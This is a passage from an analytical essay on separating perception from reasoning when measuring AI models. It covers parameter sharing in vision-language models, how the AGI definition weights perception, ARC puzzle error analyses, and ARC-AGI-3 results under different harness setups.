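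The experiment also gives a fairly direct estimate of the weight *w* for an encoder. Adding an encoder slightly lowered text scores, perhaps because it used computation that could have gone to training on more text. It is therefore reasonable to subtract all of the encoder's parameters when comparing models on text.

### When one network handles both

Visual parameters are much harder to subtract when a model has no separate vision encoder. Gemma 4 12B replaces the 550-million-parameter encoder of its larger relatives with a simple 35-million-parameter projection. Subtracting the dedicated vision parameters would remove 0.3% of the 12B model and 1.8% of the 31B model, although both can interpret images. The 12B model has to do most of its visual processing in parameters that it also uses for text.

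Brown and colleagues tracked where this happens by measuring how much each layer changes the model's internal representation of an image. In a 28-layer network without an encoder, the representation kept changing through shared layers 4 to 13. They also built a version with vision-only modules inside the first eight layers, where most of the change then happened. This version answered visual questions about as well as the model with a separate encoder. Putting the modules in the last eight layers instead didn't help.

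As with Baidu's model, removing the vision-only modules would leave behind whatever the shared parameters had learned from images.

Networks can also learn how to divide the work. Shukor and colleagues trained models with several experts and let each model learn which expert should handle each token. Some experts came to handle mostly images and others mostly text, and this specialization was stronger in the early and last layers than in the middle ones. Learned assignment worked better than assigning experts to images or text in advance. An analyst could use each expert's share of image tokens to estimate *P*, but that wouldn't show whether the expert does similar work for both kinds of input.

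Two 2026 studies suggest different answers to that question. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports that removing a pattern of internal activity that linked vision and language made models worse at spatial problems written in text, but not at logic problems used for comparison. So some of what a model learns from images seems to help it reason about space without an image. In some models, though, image training had only strengthened a pattern that already existed, so it can't explain the whole effect.

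*Lost in the Grid* (2026) describes a skill that hardly transferred. Researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B to read positions on a board. One copy got 20,000 questions with pictures of the boards, and the other got the same questions with the boards written out as text. The model's vision encoder holds about 7% of its parameters, according to *VITAL* (2026).

| Training | Accuracy with pictures (%) | Accuracy with text (%) |
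|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 100 | 25.8 |
| Text | 20.8 | 100 |

The two results are compatible, because a narrow skill learned in a short round of extra training may well stay tied to the format of the examples, whereas months of mixed training could produce more general ideas about space. They suggest that *w* for a shared network depends on the task, and could be close to 1 for logic but lower for spatial problems.

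### Does training on images help text reasoning?

The timing of visual training seems to matter a lot. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) trained models on the same 56 billion tokens of text and image captions in different orders. They then tested the models on HellaSwag, a text benchmark in which models choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. Random guessing scores 25%.

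| Order of training (1-billion-parameter model) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|
| Text and captions mixed from the start | 48.6 |
| Text first, then a mixture with 78% captions | 45.7 |
| All the text first, then only captions | 31.4 |

The collapse in the last row probably reflects forgetting, since the final training stage included no ordinary text. It doesn't show that processing images harms reasoning. Adding captions late raised the loss on text by about the same amount at every model size. The benefit to caption prediction shrank as models grew, so mixing captions in from the start became the better choice for larger models.

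Liew and colleagues also estimated that a caption token helped a model with 300 million parameters learn text about as much as 0.44 text tokens did, while a text token helped it learn captions only about as much as 0.013 caption tokens did. Captions contain words as well as pictures, so some or all of their usefulness for learning text may come from the words.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting that training on text and images together improved the model's ability with both. It also reports that including a small, constant proportion of visual data throughout training worked better than adding images late, which agrees with Liew and colleagues' results. The claim that images improved text ability is harder to assess, because other things about the model also changed.

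In a cleaner comparison, Brown and colleagues continued training a language model with 1.7 billion parameters either on text alone or on a mixture of text and images. All the versions trained on images scored within a point of the text-only version on text questions. At this scale, visual training had little effect on general text ability, though an average could hide a gain on spatial problems.

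Training on text can also affect vision. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts text, images and sound, got better on average at reasoning about images and sound after it was trained to reason using only text. It ended up about two points ahead of a version trained on audio and video, and the training took less computation. But the text-only training also made the model less accurate at seeing and hearing.

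## AI test scores with and without perception

Designers of intelligence tests, like people who count neurons or parameters, must choose whether to include perception, in their case questions about pictures and sounds. Perception is easier to separate from test scores than from neuron or parameter counts, because the designer has already sorted the questions by ability. But the sorting is imperfect, since a question labelled as reasoning may also test visual perception if it is presented as a picture.

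### Ten equally weighted abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper bases its test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists built from over a century of data on which test scores rise and fall together. The hierarchy has *g* at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow abilities below those. The test adapts ten of the broad abilities for AI, each worth 10 points out of 100.

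| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Without visual and auditory processing, 80 points remain. GPT-4 has 27 of them (33.75%) and GPT-5 has 47 (58.75%), so the gap between the models falls from 30 percentage points to 25. GPT-5's score hardly changes because it earned half of the 20 perceptual points, close to its average on everything else. GPT-4 earned none, so excluding them raises its score by almost 7 percentage points.

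The same figures show what other weights would do. If sight and hearing together make up a fraction *q* of the score, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = 25 + 25q$$

| Weight on sight and hearing | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.8 | 58.8 | 25 |
| 20% (as published) | 27 | 57 | 30 |
| 50% | 16.9 | 54.4 | 37.5 |

GPT-5 leads whatever weight perception is given, but the weight affects how much progress OpenAI seems to have made between the two models.

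As with the visual cortex, the result depends on where perception ends. Visual processing includes generating images, and auditory processing includes speaking in a natural voice. These outputs account for 4 of GPT-5's 10 points on the two abilities. If we keep them and remove the rest of both abilities, the scores are about 31% and 59%. But 8 of the 10 points for working memory are for remembering sounds, images or combinations of the two. If we remove those as well as the two perceptual abilities, the scores are 37.5% and 62.5%, and the gap is again 25 points.

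### Why include perception, and why 20%?

Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". They kept visual and auditory processing because they consider interpreting pictures and sounds part of thinking. They also compare intelligence to an engine, whose performance is limited by its worst parts, and note that weak visual reasoning makes it hard for AI agents to work in complicated digital environments.

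These are good reasons to give perception some weight, but they don't justify 20% in particular. Perception gets 20% because two of the ten abilities on the list are perceptual. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), an earlier version of the theory of human abilities listed 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones. If they had also kept smell and touch, perception would have made up a third of the score.

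*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, separates the theory from later decisions about how to apply it to AI. Psychologists developed the theory before the current arguments about AGI, so they didn't choose its list of abilities to favour a particular model. But the weights and adapted tests are recent choices, and the theory's long record with people doesn't support them.

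Other researchers who used the same theory made different choices. The model of human-AI coevolution reduces the ten abilities to two dimensions and leaves out visual and auditory processing entirely. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of its generality score to a single domain for sensing and movement, and the other half to the average of several kinds of reasoning, one of them visual. An AI that reasoned perfectly but couldn't sense or move would score 50% on this measure, while an AI with full marks for everything except sight and hearing would score 80% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure.

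In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to ordinary averaging because a model's strengths can hide a complete inability in another area. Fourati combines the ten scores using a range of averages, from the ordinary one to much stricter ones that fall to almost zero if any single score is zero, and then takes the mean of the results. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24% (Fourati used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5).

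Applying this formula to the eight non-perceptual abilities gives about 11% for GPT-4 and 23% for GPT-5. GPT-4 gains because two of its four zeros are excluded. GPT-5 doesn't gain, because its only zero is for long-term memory storage, which now counts as one ability in eight instead of one in ten. GPT-5's lead on the stricter measure is therefore also smaller when perception is left out, but poor memory affects the result far more than poor perception does.

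Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They say other weights could be reasonable and the total could be misleading, and they recommend publishing a model's score on each ability alongside the total.

### What GPT-5 was missing

Perception made up 20% of the possible points but a larger share of the points GPT-5 lost. GPT-5 lost 43 of 100 points, including 10 for visual and auditory processing and 6 for working memory with images, sounds or both. It lost another 7 for speed. It was fast at reading, writing and arithmetic but slow or unable to respond when the task involved pictures, sounds or a mouse pointer. Between 16 and 23 of the 43 lost points were therefore related to perception or acting on it.

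*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, adds some of the missing reasoning points to this list. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points for induction, which means working out a rule from examples. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common test of induction, a person chooses the shape that completes a pattern. When the puzzles were described in words instead of shown as pictures, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Subtracting the two perceptual abilities would leave this kind of perceptual failure in the reasoning part of the score.

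As of August 2026, the web page where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it doesn't show whether newer models have closed these gaps. We can't reliably fill in the missing scores from other benchmarks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against many proposed tests of general intelligence. It found strong results on several dimensions, but nobody had directly tested the model on some of the others.

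### Seeing the grid and finding the rule

François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) has been one of the best-known tests of machine reasoning since 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require little knowledge and most people find them easy, so researchers often took low AI scores as a sign of poor reasoning.

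Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, suspected that the models couldn't see the puzzles properly. They pointed out that people also struggle when the same grids are printed as rows of numbers. To separate the two skills, they split the task into two stages:

1. A model described each image in words, paying attention to objects, colours and shapes. It saw only one image at a time, so it couldn't compare grids and give away the rule.
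2. A model received the images together with the descriptions, and had to find the rule and solve the puzzle.

Wang and colleagues used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a simplified version of ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees drawings that share a concept and drawings that don't, and has to decide which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, some objects make a board light up, and the solver has to predict what a new set of objects will do. GPT-4o did both stages for the first two sets, and LLaVA-1.5 did both for ACRE. Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of 200 puzzles and assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong.

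| Puzzles | Solved, images only (%) | Solved, with descriptions (%) | Errors due to perception, images only (%) | Errors due to perception, with descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | 8 | 20 | 89 | 65 |
| Bongard-LOGO | 62 | 73 | 84 | 48 |
| ACRE | 22 | 34.5 | 84 | 78 |

With images only, perception accounted for 103 of the 120 errors (86%) and reasoning for the other 17. Wang and colleagues give a summary figure of about 80% for perception's share.

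Better perception would not necessarily have solved 86% of the failed puzzles, because counting only the first mistake hides some weak reasoning. A model that misreads a grid doesn't get a fair test of its reasoning. This effect appears in the results with descriptions, where perception errors fell by 41, from 103 to 62, but reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34, for a net gain of only 24 solved puzzles.

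Describing each image may also help for reasons unrelated to sight, since it gives a model more computation and a chance to organise the material before it looks for a rule. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement entirely to perception, but they didn't test a version in which the model wrote the same amount of extra text without describing the images.

A second experiment with ACRE gives stronger evidence. LLaVA-1.5 solved 22% of the puzzles alone and 82.5% when given GPT-4o's descriptions of the pictures. GPT-4o itself solved 93%. The descriptions therefore closed about 85% of the gap between the two models, and the sample of remaining errors contained no perception errors. On these puzzles, LLaVA-1.5 could do most of the reasoning once it had these descriptions.

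These were fairly old models even in 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models now. AI scores on ARC puzzles can understate how well a model reasons if it sees badly, but they can also overstate it if the model finds a shortcut. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined the rules that models gave to explain their answers to a similar set of puzzles. Some correct answers relied on patterns that the designers hadn't intended and that were less abstract than the real rule.

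### Memory and ARC-AGI-3

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score is based on the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the AI takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that this ratio is squared, so an AI that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for that level. When the test came out in March 2026, people had solved every game and the leading models all scored below 1%.

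On the standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to results the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. Astra also scored 100%, but Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Comparing that score with Fable's 79% isn't fair unless Fable also gets a setup suited to it.

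The evidence suggests that the adapted setup helps Astra by improving its memory rather than its perception of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups for the previous version of the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The adapted setup raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. The gain was largest at low reasoning effort, where the score rose from 17.5% to 98%.

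OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

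In both cases the model received each frame as text, so the extra points can't have come from a clearer picture. They came from remembering what it had already seen and worked out. (A grid written as text still has to be interpreted, since the model has to notice that certain neighbouring symbols form a wall or a key. But it had to do that in both setups.)

The Decoder mentions another result that seems to rule out perception as the main problem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a setup hand-built for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder concludes that the model could perceive the games and that the hand-made strategies didn't transfer. This is plausible but not certain, because the setup may also have specified which objects to look for in the familiar game.

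### When a description does part of the task

Describing a test image to a model removes an irrelevant obstacle if the description supplies only what the test isn't meant to measure and leaves the rest of the task as hard as before. Animal researchers similarly try to make sure that a fish can see and reach the food before they attribute its failure to low intelligence. If a matrix puzzle is meant to measure reasoning, it is reasonable to describe it to a model with poor vision. But if a test measures whether the model can do office work from screenshots, seeing the screen is part of the job, and a description would hide a real weakness.

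It is harder to say whether a description leaves the reasoning untouched. One of Wang and colleagues' examples contains a green shape and a small block of four squares, and the position of a yellow square in the block shows how far to turn the shape. Someone could describe the grid in three ways:

- A list of the colour of every square gives nothing away, but it may be harder to use than the picture.
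- "A green shape, and a small block with one yellow corner" picks out the two things that matter and leaves the solver to connect them.
- "A green shape, and a block showing how far to turn it" gives away the rule.

Wang and colleagues aim for something like the second description in their instructions. They count grouping squares into objects as perception because people do it instantly. But a solver often has to decide what counts as an object before finding the rule, and a good description may already include that decision. The problem is worse in Bongard-LOGO, where naming a shape could reveal the concept the solver must discover. It is smallest in ACRE, where a list of the objects in each picture doesn't show which of them light up the board. The ACRE results are therefore the best evidence that poor perception can look like poor reasoning.

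Chollet has suggested a rule for test setups that could also apply to descriptions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to setups built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every user. By this standard, a general-purpose image describer would be fair, but one tuned to mention the features that ARC rules tend to use would not. Wang and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each set of puzzles, but used the same ones for every puzzle in a set and asked only for features that people notice anyway, so their instructions fall somewhere in between.

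People who can see the puzzle clearly could serve as a useful control group. If they also do better when given the description, the description must provide more than sight does.

Researchers also need to decide which system to credit with a score. LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o together scored 82.5% on ACRE, which is good evidence about LLaVA-1.5's reasoning but would be misleading as LLaVA-1.5's score in a ranking of complete systems. Similarly, when a model has tools for writing and running code, ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

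*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that ARC tests reasoning about shapes and space, although its designers present it as a test of general reasoning. Leaving out language makes the puzzles fair to people who speak different languages, but may make them unfair to language models. But giving the models descriptions and the people pictures wouldn't put them on equal terms, because people would still have to perceive the puzzles themselves, even if that takes them little effort.

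The difficulty disappears if the model writes the description itself. While playing ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. The model relied heavily on these notes, but because it wrote them during the game, they count as part of its own performance.
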